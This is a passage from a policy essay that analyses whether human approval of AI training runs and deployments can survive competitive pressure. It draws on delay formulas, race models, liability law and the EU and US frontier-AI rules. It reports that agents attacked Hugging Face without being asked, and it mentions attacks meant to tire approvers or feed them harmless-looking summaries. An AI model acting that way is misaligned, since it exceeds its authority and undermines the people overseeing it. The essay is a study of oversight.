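With so much machine time, every arrangement speeds up research about threefold, so a company would gain almost nothing by dropping its approvals.

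Sixty days is a plausible figure. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can now take three months or more. Buying more chips does not necessarily shorten them, because some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one.

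A long run also makes it easier to overlap approvals with other work. The head of research can study intermediate versions of the model during training and be ready to decide about internal use on the day it ends. Before she approves the start, the chips can be used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

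Chan and colleagues mention two ways AI might avoid the long training run: improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training, and making training more efficient, so that a model reaches a given level sooner. They say it is unclear how far either can go. If such methods cut the machine time from 60 days to six, the six days of approvals would nearly double the length of the cycle.

Some models of self-improvement predict that AI capability would grow towards infinity by a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this can happen only if the time per improvement cycle approaches zero. If cycles have a fixed minimum length, it cannot happen, however large the improvement in each cycle, although growth could still be extremely fast. A training run that nobody can shorten sets such a minimum, and so does an approval that always takes two days.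 Where machine time already sets the minimum at 60 days, the approvals hardly change it.

How much of the cycle stays fixed depends partly on whether computing power limits AI research, which is disputed. One argument is that researchers have to test ideas by experiment, so a million AI researchers sharing the old number of chips might spend most of their time waiting. The opposing argument is that better researchers may need fewer chips, because they choose more promising experiments, run them at small scale and extrapolate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined data on four developers from 2014 to 2024 and found support for both arguments. When they compared spending on computing power and staff as prices changed, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can readily replace computing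 power. When they allowed for experiments having to grow with the largest models, the estimate was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. They had only 27 observations and assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training.

Other work leaves the dispute open. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that pay off more at large scale, which would support the view that chips are the limit. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They also report Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research effort, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate once AI does all the research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But in one calculation from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*,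 allowing for limited computing power cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1.

Even if computing power does limit research, approvals can still add a lot to the total time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress only about 30 times. At that pace, 180 days of work still shrink to six, and six days of approvals double the total. Approvals add a negligible share only if computing power limits the speedup to about three times, as in the example. In that case, research is not about to accelerate out of control, and there is less need to slow it. If computing power matters little, the intelligence explosion that people fear becomes more likely, and each day of waiting sets a developer back further.

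### Whether a cheap approval is worth having

Several of these savings come from reviewing less of the work. A person who samples sees only part of it, and one who relies on an AI summary sees only what the AI included. The fastest kind of approval is nominal approval, which someone gives without understanding or checking the work. In an online discussion of red lines for AI, one participant argued that a person who rubber-stamps AI decisions might hardly slow an intelligence explosion, especially at very aggressive companies. That is correct under the delay formula, since a click takes seconds. Nominal approval would also satisfy the Beijing statement's demand for explicit human approval, if the statement is read literally.

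Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, imagines software development in which machines turn customers' complaints into changes, other machines review the changes, and people "rubber stamp in the morning". Ronacher objects that machines cannot be accountable, so people have to understand what the machines produce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that separate approval of each action is already under strain. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire approvers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Having AI prepare the evidence saves a lot of time, but it is also the easiest way to mislead the approver.

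The objection applies to some ways of saving time more than others. Asking for approval less often can improve each decision. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that the quality of review can fall when requests become too frequent or rushed, and a person who decides on four runs a year can give each one a week. A rota that covers nights also shortens the wait without reducing the time reviewers spend reading. Delay is a poor measure of care because a reviewer may spend only ten minutes of a two-day wait on the request.

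Defenders of quick approvals can also reply that an approver earns her keep through rare refusals. Suppose that a fraction p of requests would lead to a disaster, that she catches a fraction c of those, and that each disaster costs L days of progress, or harm worth as much. An approval that delays work by d days is worth having if

p·c·L > d

If one run in 200 is disastrous, the approver catches half of those runs and each approval adds one day, then approval is worthwhile only if a disaster would do harm equivalent to more than 400 days of delay. If approval adds only six hours, the threshold falls to 100 days. A company's own losses may not reach either figure, but the harm from an accident that hurts people outside the company easily could. Refusals add almost nothing to the average wait. If the approver turns down one request in 200 and the team asks again, an average two-day approval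 takes 2.01 days. If she approves every request without checking it, the approval prevents no disasters, however severe they would be.

How often an approver refuses doesn't show whether she is careless or strict. A careless approver rarely refuses, but a strict one also rarely refuses when her teams know her standards and fix problems before they ask. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests testing reviewers by slipping outputs known to be bad into the stream of requests and counting how many they catch.

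The calculation leaves out the time lost after a refusal, which is where the claim that approvals take little time is weakest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company's new safety requirements slow the release of models, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. Help Net Security reports that tighter security in OpenAI's research environments caused significant delays. A two-week pause, such as OpenAI's that summer, would last as long as five of the 2.8-day projects. But most of this time is spent building safeguards and gathering evidence. An AI reviewer that applied the same standard would have caused much the same delay, so the delay comes more from the standard than from having a person apply it.

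An approval therefore delays work, gives someone a veto and leaves a record, and a company can have any one of these without the others. A fixed waiting period would delay work without anyone having to make a decision. Ord lists speed limits on monthly gains in capability separately from meaningful human control, and people who mainly want to slow AI research would do better to ask for such a limit than for required approvals. A person can hold a veto without delaying work, for example if a run starts on schedule but she can halt it at any time. Her veto is useful only to the extent that she can recognise a reason to use it.

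Recording an approval takes almost no time, and the record later shows who agreed to what, and on which evidence. *Agent-Native Applications* sets out a design in which the system records the reviewer's decision before the work resumes. Even if the reviewer signs without reading the evidence, the signature identifies someone who has to answer for the run, which may matter in court. It can also mislead an investigator, because signatures look the same whether or not anyone read the evidence. The reviewer would need a few more minutes to note what she read, what she asked and what she had the team change.

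## The view that competition will remove the approvals

A careful approval may benefit the public far more than the days of delay harm it, but only the developer that keeps the approval is delayed. People who expect competition to remove the approvals start from this disadvantage, which grows as AI improves.

### The reward for dropping approvals

A project with approvals takes W/s + k·d days, and the same project without them takes W/s. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which a developer speeds up its research when it drops them:

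1 + k·d·s/W

The project with 180 days of work at the old speed and six days of approvals takes 1.03 times as long as it would without approvals when AI works at that speed (s = 1), 1.33 times as long when s is 10, and 4.3 times as long when s is 100.

Suppose two developers are level and one drops its approvals. At s = 1, that developer needs about 15 years to get one project ahead. At s = 10 it needs 72 days, and at s = 100 a little over two days. A manager could ignore a rival gaining at the first rate, but would find it very hard to ignore one that gains three projects a week.

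Developers gain less from dropping approvals if machine time takes up most of the project or if approvals are already quick. When s is 100, a developer with a single six-hour approval and no machine time gains only 14% in speed by dropping it. But 14% could still matter in a close race, and the gain grows as s rises. At s = 1,000, dropping the same approval would more than double the speed of research.

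### A game between two developers

Both developers can end up dropping approvals even if both prefer a world in which approvals survive. A reward for dropping them doesn't by itself explain this, but a simple game shows how it can happen. The numbers are invented and measure how well each developer does, with A's result first.

| | B keeps approvals | B drops approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approvals | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
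| A drops approvals | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its approvals, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its approvals, A gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping them. Whatever B does, A does better by dropping its approvals, and the same is true for B. So both drop them and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept them. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

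Dropping the approvals gains a developer exactly 1 whether the rival keeps or drops them, so a penalty above 1 makes keeping them the better choice in both cases. The penalty might come from a court, a regulator or a pact between developers. It has to rise if faster AI increases the gain from dropping. If the payoff for dropping alone goes from 4 to 6, for example, the penalty has to exceed 3, and a fine that worked when s was 10 may be too small when s is 100.

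### Companies and countries that fall behind

John Schulman, then a researcher at OpenAI, foresaw this pressure when he proposed a strict kind of approval. In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), he expected that AI would outperform people at basically all jobs and that companies run by AI would operate much faster than those run by people. He suggested building AI systems that ask a human before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "okay", and the AI might have to teach her the background and then quiz her on it.

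Schulman called the idea deeply flawed and expected a lot of pressure to get rid of the requirement because it would slow things down. His version would be especially exposed to that pressure, because teaching and testing the approver increases d. A hurried company gains most by dropping the approvals that do the most to keep people in charge. But Schulman thought a more serious flaw was that regulators might keep people in jobs that AI should be allowed to do, as he believed had happened with conductors on the New York subway.

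In a later interview with Schulman, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied Amdahl's law to whole companies. He argued that a firm that keeps people in all the important places would lose to one that doesn't, and he thought the same would happen to countries. Schulman answered that if this were true, regulation would have to forbid companies with no humans in the loop, and either every country or all the providers of AI models would have to agree. He was less sure that it would be true, because AI-run firms might do better most of the time but still malfunction badly in unusual situations, which would give their owners a practical reason to keep people involved.

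*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and others, takes the argument about losing firms further. It expects developers with rigorous safety procedures to be slower and to risk losing to less scrupulous ones, so that even companies that want to take more care end up following them. One of its examples is the Ford Pinto, which was developed in only 25 months under pressure from foreign competitors and whose fuel tank could explode in rear collisions. The example supports the claim that rivalry makes companies cut corners, but it is weaker evidence that competition removes approvals, since a company can rush its testing and still have every manager sign.

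Their account of rivalry between states is more relevant here. In an imagined story, military leaders insist for years on a human in the loop for major decisions, but human control is "gradually phased out" because responses take too long. The leaders would prefer every country to automate less, but they automate because they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. This has the same structure as the game between A and B, with much higher stakes. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that a government might accept a 10% chance of human extinction if it believed the alternative was a 99% chance of losing a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise predicts that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. A government that thinks this way is unlikely to insist on a two-day wait at its own leading developer.

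Another version of the argument doesn't require any developer to decide to drop its approvals. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection operates wherever competing systems vary, and that competition among corporations and militaries will favour AI agents that automate human roles. By the same reasoning, developers with slow approvals would lose customers, staff and investment to faster ones, until only the faster ones were left at the frontier. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites a related argument by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, that competition constrains what happens on a large scale even if everyone can make uncompetitive choices for a while.

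However, selection is weaker here than in biology. There are only a handful of frontier developers, they have very different amounts of money and computing power, and one that is 10% slower may survive for years. A company can therefore choose to keep its approvals if they put it at a 10% disadvantage, but probably not if the disadvantage is fourfold, unless its rivals are held back as well.

### A model of the race

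*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far n competing teams would cut their precautions in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

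The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level slightly has a better chance of winning, but it also runs a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n equal teams, those cases make up 1/n of the total. The more teams there are, the less the extra risk costs each of them. In equilibrium, the probability of disaster is

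1 − µ/(e·n)

or zero if µ is at least e·n. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

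More teams make a disaster more likely in every row, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. For five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving e cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

Surprisingly, knowing where they stand can make teams less cautious, because the leader can then take exactly as much risk as it needs to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

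An approval is one of the precautions a team might cut. If skill matters a great deal (a large µ), cutting approvals gains the team little. If AI does most of the research and rivals have similar AI, teams differ less in skill, so the days saved by cutting approvals matter more. That resembles a fall in µ, which always raises the risk in this model.

The model leaves out a lot. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond when a rival changes course. All teams feel the same enmity, and the first AI is so powerful that second place has no value of its own. The model also doesn't distinguish human approval from other precautions, so a team could reach a high safety level with an AI reviewer or a low one with a careless human. Later work models the industry more realistically. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues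 in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues about the number of teams.

### Risk, secrecy and the value of a lead

In the game between A and B, dropping the approvals always pays. That may be wrong if it also makes an accident at the developer itself more likely. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, studies a similar choice, in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting it brings a player a benefit of 1 and causes an expected damage of r, which both players suffer equally. If both start, the damage might add up to 2r. It might also stay at r, for example if such a process either always ends in catastrophe or never does. The outcome depends on r:

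| Expected damage | If damage adds up | If it doesn't add up |
|---|---|---|
| r below ½ | Both start and are better off | Both start and are better off |
| r between ½ and 1 | Both start and are worse off | Both start and are better off |
| r above 1 | Neither starts | Both starting and neither starting are both stable |

Only one of the six cells is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If r is above 1 and damage adds up, starting is a mistake even for a selfish player. If dropping approvals were that dangerous, selfish developers would keep them even if there were no penalty for dropping them.

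Conitzer compares the bottom right cell to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't. But if one of them does and the house is that flammable, it will burn down anyway, so the other may as well light some too. Conitzer thinks people could reach this bad outcome through habit, because they always used to light small candles and now only large ones are for sale. Developers that already have approvals start from the better outcome, and they can stay there as long as each trusts the others to keep theirs.

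That trust is fragile because nobody knows r. Developers will estimate it differently, and the most optimistic developer will drop its approvals first. The others then face a rival without approvals, and in this case their best response is to drop theirs too. Each developer also counts only the damage it suffers itself, so r would be small for an accident that ruined thousands of strangers but cost the company a modest fine.

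Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can adjust their speed continually. Safety advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If this risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

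A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The firms would rather pace themselves together than race together if the effective yearly risk of disaster is at least

(1 − g)·(α − β)

Suppose that safety advances at half the firms' top speed and that racing together raises each firm's profit by about 20% a year. The firms would then prefer joint restraint only if the risk of disaster were at least 10% a year. Most people would want them to slow down at a much lower risk. The threshold is high because the firms in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also considered harm to society.

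Restraint also depends on what rivals can see. Approvals are internal, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has dropped them. If a rival takes a month to find out, the company that dropped its approvals is by then less than half a project ahead when s is 10, but almost 13 projects ahead when s is 100. In the second case, the rival would respond too late for the threat of its doing the same to deter the company. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing gets harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its internal capabilities.

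This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where more information raised the risk. But the teams in that model choose once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to detect a rival that stops cooperating. For approvals, the useful information is whether the rival still requires them, which a company could disclose without publishing how good its models are.

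People who are behind may drop precautions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a race in which an unsafe option let them develop faster. Those who were behind chose it more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. An experimental game is very different from a company with lawyers and a board, but the result suggests that the developer in second place deserves more attention than the leader.

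Finally, the lead may be worth less than the racers think. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that several independent catastrophic risks, including misuse and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, would remain even after someone built a general AI that did what its owner wanted. The winner could not use its AI freely without risking a catastrophe that would hurt it too, so the race is not winner-takes-all. If so, e is lower than the racers believe, and so is the gain from dropping approvals unilaterally. This helps only if the people making the decision agree, and a company trying to raise money on the promise of being first has reasons to believe the opposite.

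### How approvals erode

A developer under pressure can weaken its approvals in small steps, each with a respectable reason, without abolishing them. The changes below show how that might happen in the project with three two-day approvals when s is 100. Each change adds to the earlier ones.

| Change to the rules | Average days of waiting | Days for the project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7.8 |
| Staff may use a new model without separate approval | 4 | 5.8 |
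| Only the larger half of training runs needs approval | 3 | 4.8 |
| The approver must answer within one day | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| No answer within six hours counts as a yes | about 0.4 | 2.2 |
| An AI reviewer answers at once, and she may overrule it | about 0 | 1.8 |

By the end, research goes 4.3 times as fast, the same speedup as if the company had dropped the approvals. But the policy still names the head of research as the person who approves large runs and releases, and the company can still truthfully say that a human has the final word.

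Some of these steps are ones a sensible company would take to make approvals quick and easy. They are good design, rather than erosion, if she would still stop a dangerous run. Default approval does badly on this test because a request that arrives while she is on a plane goes through unread. With the AI reviewer, she has to notice a mistake in a decision that has already taken effect. Conitzer sees a similar danger even when people still approve each step, since they may lose track of what is happening and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe.

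A rule that covers every training run above a fixed amount of computing power can also become less strict without anyone editing it. As training gets more efficient, a run just below the threshold can produce a model that would have needed approval a year earlier. To keep the rule as strict as it was, someone has to lower the threshold, which means arguing for more delay when delay is becoming a bigger disadvantage.

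This kind of erosion also fits how rivals respond to each other. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team slightly reduces its precautions in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium. When a developer shortens a deadline from two days to one, its rivals have a reason to shorten theirs but no obvious breach to protest.

### Pressure without a rival

Some of the pressure to remove approvals would exist even without competitors. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, then let an AI agent work on it overnight. The agent found improvements he had missed despite two decades of such work. In a March 2026 interview, No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, Autoresearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, he concluded that to get the most from these tools, you have to "remove yourself as the bottleneck".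 He imagined a laboratory in which people and AI systems add ideas to a shared queue, agents test them, and some people perhaps check what worked and merge it "sometimes".

Nobody was racing Karpathy to train that model. He wanted results, and waiting for him to look at each experiment delayed them. He even felt nervous when he left some of the AI use he had paid for unspent. A researcher with thousands of chips may feel the same about a run that is ready at two in the morning. Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026. According to TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic*, he was to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

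Karpathy's advice was mostly about choosing settings and reading results, which people had done because AI was not yet able to. He did not propose abolishing the approval of large runs. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that he limited his advice to areas with objective metrics and expected AI to do worse at anything "softer". Whether a model is safe to release is one of those softer questions. He also let an agent run the lights, heating and security cameras in his house but did not give it his email or calendar, partly because he was still suspicious of it.

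## The view that law, liability and mutual commitments can keep the approvals

Competition is most likely to end an approval when the developer would gain speed by dropping it and lose nothing. People who expect approvals to last argue that dropping one carries several risks, which together could outweigh the gain in speed even if none does alone. The developer might break a law, or an executive might be sued. An outside assessor might report the change, and rivals that had kept their approvals because everyone else did might then drop theirs. A run that nobody checked might also ruin the company.

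### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York mostly require developers to assess risks and report them. None of these laws requires human approval for a training run or for the use of AI in AI research.

| Rule | Applies | Duties that come closest to an approval |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to oversee a system in use and stop it |
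| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee |

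Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, override it and stop the system. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit and policing, but not AI research. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

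Article 14 does require human approval for software that identifies people at a distance, for example from a street camera. The user may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. European lawmakers can therefore write a mandatory approval into law, but they did not write one for AI research, and they excluded most research, testing and development that happens before a model goes on the market.

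Developers who sell general-purpose models in the EU have separate duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold, which may be before training ends, but it can carry on without waiting for an answer. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

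California's SB 53 comes closer to covering the head of research's decision. It applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review their risk assessments when they decide to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The statute is written on the assumption that somebody makes this decision, but the developer can choose who.

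The developer must then follow the framework it published. If the framework gives the decision to the head of research, starting without her approval breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that takes in $10 billion a year earns more than that in an hour, so the fine will not deter a developer that gains weeks by skipping the approval.

Publicity may be a stronger deterrent. A company can legally remove the approver from its framework, but it has to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. SB 53 therefore makes at least the larger steps in weakening an approval public, though a smaller one, such as cutting her deadline from two days to one, might not count as material.

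The company also decides what to put in the framework. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He concludes that developers will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and work from another. A company can drop an approval much more easily if it appears only in the working document.

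New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Developers have to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. The attorney general enforces the law in both states. A developer can comply with either law without a person ever approving a run.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), credits the accord with advocating steps similar to Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators. However, signatories cannot be sued for ignoring the accord, and having controls and auditors does not mean that a person approves particular runs.

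### What new laws might require

Amodei's essay, published on 30 November 2026, outlines a stricter federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the essay's proposals. Developers would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.

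Competition would be less likely to remove the government's power to block than an approval inside a company, because a developer can't drop a veto it doesn't hold, however much time that would save. The industry as a whole could lobby for faster decisions, and an agency with too few experts might approve whatever it receives. But a laxer agency would be laxer with every developer, so none would gain on its rivals. The assessments look weaker, and even thezvi, who supports them, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

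An article in the National Law Review proposes a rule much closer to a required approval. Companies would classify AI systems by how independently they operate, and a person would have to give documented approval before a model could modify itself or build its successor. This resembles the first red line of the Beijing statement but adds a written record. It would be much easier for a regulator to check that the record exists than to check that the person who signed it understood what they were approving.

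Amodei also proposes a "speed limit" that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and may lengthen it. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also favours domestic regulation. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country. The group's proposals include caps on computing power and a compulsory delay before a new model may do AI research.

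A lag of this kind slows research much less than its length suggests, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the wait to AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. In the model, superintelligence arrived 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. Both delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk.

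The earlier chain of 180-day projects, in which each generation doubles the speed of research for the next, shows why. During a 60-day wait after the first model is finished, researchers continue at the old speed and complete 60 days of the work on the second generation. The remaining 120 days of work take 60 days at double speed. The second generation takes 120 days in total, only 30 more than it would without the wait.

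| Rule after each generation | Days for ten generations |
|---|---|
| No wait | 360 |
| 14-day wait, other research continues | 407 |
| 60-day wait, other research continues | 516 |
| 60 days in which all research stops | 900 |

By the ninth generation, developers finish models faster than the required wait allows them to be used, so several sit unused while earlier models build the next one. The rule delays the use of each model but doesn't limit how many generations developers can complete in the meantime.

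Even so, a compulsory wait could do a lot to preserve one approval, the head of research's decision on whether staff may use a new model for capability research. If nobody may use the model for that purpose for 60 days, she can take 50 days to decide without delaying anything. A rival that skipped this decision would gain no time. The wait would not help preserve her approval of the next training run, because researchers can start that run using the old model.

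The easiest way around the rule is to relabel capabilities work as exempt research. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts research on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) objects that the company itself decides which work counts as exempt and which as capabilities. Some research is hard to classify, because a better method for supervising models may well make them more useful too. If the rule were law, an inspector would have to judge hundreds of such cases.

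No such law exists yet. AI Futures Project holds that the US government could already make American companies pace frontier development with little preparation. One reader replied that no law allows this, so an agency would have to base a rule on an existing statute, or Congress would have to pass a new one. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of legislation, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) notes that Trump can still veto it. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI.

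Congress could also weaken what the states have done by forbidding them to regulate frontier AI and replacing SB 53 with a milder federal law. Partly for this reason, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Once a strict statute is in force, its best protection is that legislatures are slow to change laws.

### Liability and the person who signs

A company that injures people can owe them damages if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Applied to an approval, this is very close to the earlier condition p·c·L > d, which weighs the disasters an approver prevents against the delay, except that a court includes harm to strangers in the loss L. A company that expected to pay for all the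 harm it caused would want to keep every approval that is worth having for society.

A developer sued over harm after dropping its approvals would not be fully protected by showing that every rival had dropped theirs too. In 1932 the US judge Learned Hand ruled against the owners of two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, and the industry had not generally adopted them. Hand held that a whole industry can be careless. The same reasoning would make it legally risky for AI developers to abandon approvals together, even if each did so only because the others had.

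Enforcing this rule falls to the people who are injured, and they can usually sue only after the injury. They normally have to show what went wrong inside the company, and a record of who approved what helps them do that. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, links to a report of a lawsuit that tries to act sooner by asking a court to stop AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

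Liability works worst for the largest disasters. A company can't lose more than it is worth, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose that one run in 200 would do $1 trillion of harm and that the approver catches half of those runs. Each approval then prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm. But if the company is worth $200 billion, the approval is worth only $0.5 billion to its owners, so they ignore four-fifths of the benefit.

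Amodei argues that new AI laws should leave existing liability intact, so that a company that complies with them still has to pay if it was careless. thezvi agrees but adds that liability alone isn't enough. If compliance were a full defence, a company could meet a legal approval requirement with a signature from someone who had read nothing, and then avoid paying the people it harmed.

The National Law Review article proposes that each highly autonomous system have a senior individual who answers for its conduct, as brokerage firms must name supervisors for their trading systems. She would need the authority to pause the system and enough understanding to know when to do so. Because she may lose her career if a risky run fails, while the company gets most of the profit if it succeeds, she would refuse some runs that the company would rather start.

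Companies could get around personal liability by appointing someone who signs readily and promising to pay any fine she receives. The law would have to forbid such promises, and might give a regulator a say in the appointment. Even then, she could protect herself by demanding many documents without reading them.

Companies can also be liable for false statements to investors. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches is scathing about the delay but believes that some delay did occur, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A listed developer would take a similar risk if it falsely told investors that people approve its large runs. However, investors also put pressure on developers to avoid measures that slow them down. In the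 same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

### The developer's own fear of an accident

Even without a law, managers would keep some approvals because they fear what might happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he now wants to slow down because AI has started to speed up its own development and because, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wants every frontier developer to act as if its own agents had caused the incident.

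Fear of accidents has an advantage over law because the people who feel it know what is going on inside the company. An approver who is afraid of a run also has a reason to examine it properly. But no one outside the company can enforce that fear, and a developer that stops being afraid loses nothing by dropping its approvals.

A long record of success is enough to make the approver look like an expense. If one large run in 200 is disastrous and a developer makes four a year, it has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, even if nobody checks anything. Those forty successful runs would be good evidence that the risk is below one in ten, but hardly any evidence that it is below one in 200.

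Near misses help sustain the fear, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Amodei admits that the incident is easy to dismiss, since it hurt no one and did little economic damage. Prompt reports of failures at one company can alarm the others, so the state laws' duty to report incidents may do more to keep approvals than the fines.

### Assessors inside the company

Any method of keeping approvals in place depends on someone noticing when a developer drops one. As a first step, Amodei proposes that frontier developers admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how models are trained. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers. Punto Informatico reports that six METR researchers have had such access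 since mid-October 2026.

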